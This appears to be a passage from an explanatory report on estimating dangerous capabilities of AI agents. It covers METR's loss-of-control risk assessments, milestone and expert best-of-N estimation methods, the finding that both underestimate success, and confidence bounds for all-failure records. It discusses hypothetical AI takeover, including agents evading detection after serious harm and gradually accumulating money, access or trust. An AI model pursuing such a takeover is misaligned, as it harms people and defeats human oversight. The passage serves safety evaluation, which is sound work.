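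The companies could withdraw from the exercise without public notice and could redact information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It ran another such exercise from August to October 2026. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR now asks for evidence about incidents inside companies, whether agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

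### Estimating a whole task from its parts

Evaluators can also divide a dangerous task into parts and test each one. They then don't have to assume that unrelated software projects require the same abilities as the dangerous task. Testing the parts can also save a lot of computing. A model with a 10% chance of passing each of five stages completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts on average, but a few hundred runs are enough to estimate the five rates separately.

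In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers led by Mary Phuong proposed two ways to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task. The milestone method starts the agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates for all the stages. The expert best-of-N method is for tasks where the model gets stuck. At each step, the model writes several possible actions, and a program ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. A human expert then picks the first one that would make progress. If that action is in position i, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)).

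Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested both methods on ten logic, maths and Python tasks that were easy enough to run from start to finish. Most runs used GPT-4o. They ran each complete task 100 times and each milestone 100 times, so they could compare the estimates with the real success rates.

The milestone method worked well when a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The real success rate was outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. When any correct final answer counted, as it usually would in practice, the real rate was outside the interval for seven tasks. The method consistently underestimated success because agents reached the answer by routes that the milestones left out. A takeover plan would probably have many possible routes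 too. The researchers had chosen tasks whose stages depend closely on one another, which should have favoured the method, and they expect larger errors on complex real work.

The expert method underestimated success on every task, and its estimates had little correlation with the real rates. Much of the error comes from the formula, which halves the estimate at each step even if the expert always picks the model's first suggestion. A ten-step task would then get an estimate of about 0.1%, even though the model might complete it almost every time without help.

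Both methods therefore underestimated the models' capabilities, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety test. Evaluators can also overestimate an agent if they start each stage from a human's tidy solution, because the agent then doesn't have to cope with its own earlier mistakes.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (October 2026), Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues examined a different weakness of the milestone method. They asked what evaluators can conclude when an agent fails every run at every milestone, which they call a clean sheet. The answer depends on how many attempts the agent will get after the test and whether a failure sends it back to the beginning.

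Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent fails ten times at each. At 97.5% confidence, that record is compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, these are the chances of completing the whole task, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt:

| Attempts | Every failure sends the agent back to the start | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
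| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5% | almost 100% |

Ten failures per milestone are enough for evaluators to be confident that the risk is below 1% over at least 169 attempts if every failure erases all progress, but over only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. They might therefore be useful evidence about a sudden attack that has to start again after each mistake, but they are very weak evidence about a gradual takeover, in which a system could keep the money, access or trust it had already gained.

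The calculation is purely theoretical. It assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route, an assumption that failed in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues. It also assumes that the agent's chance of reaching each milestone never exceeds its rate in the test, whatever happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this second assumption can fail badly. As in the earlier examples with two kinds of run, an agent might reach every milestone in 10% of its campaigns and none in the rest. Multiplying its success rates at four milestones would predict one success in 10,000 campaigns, but one in ten would succeed.
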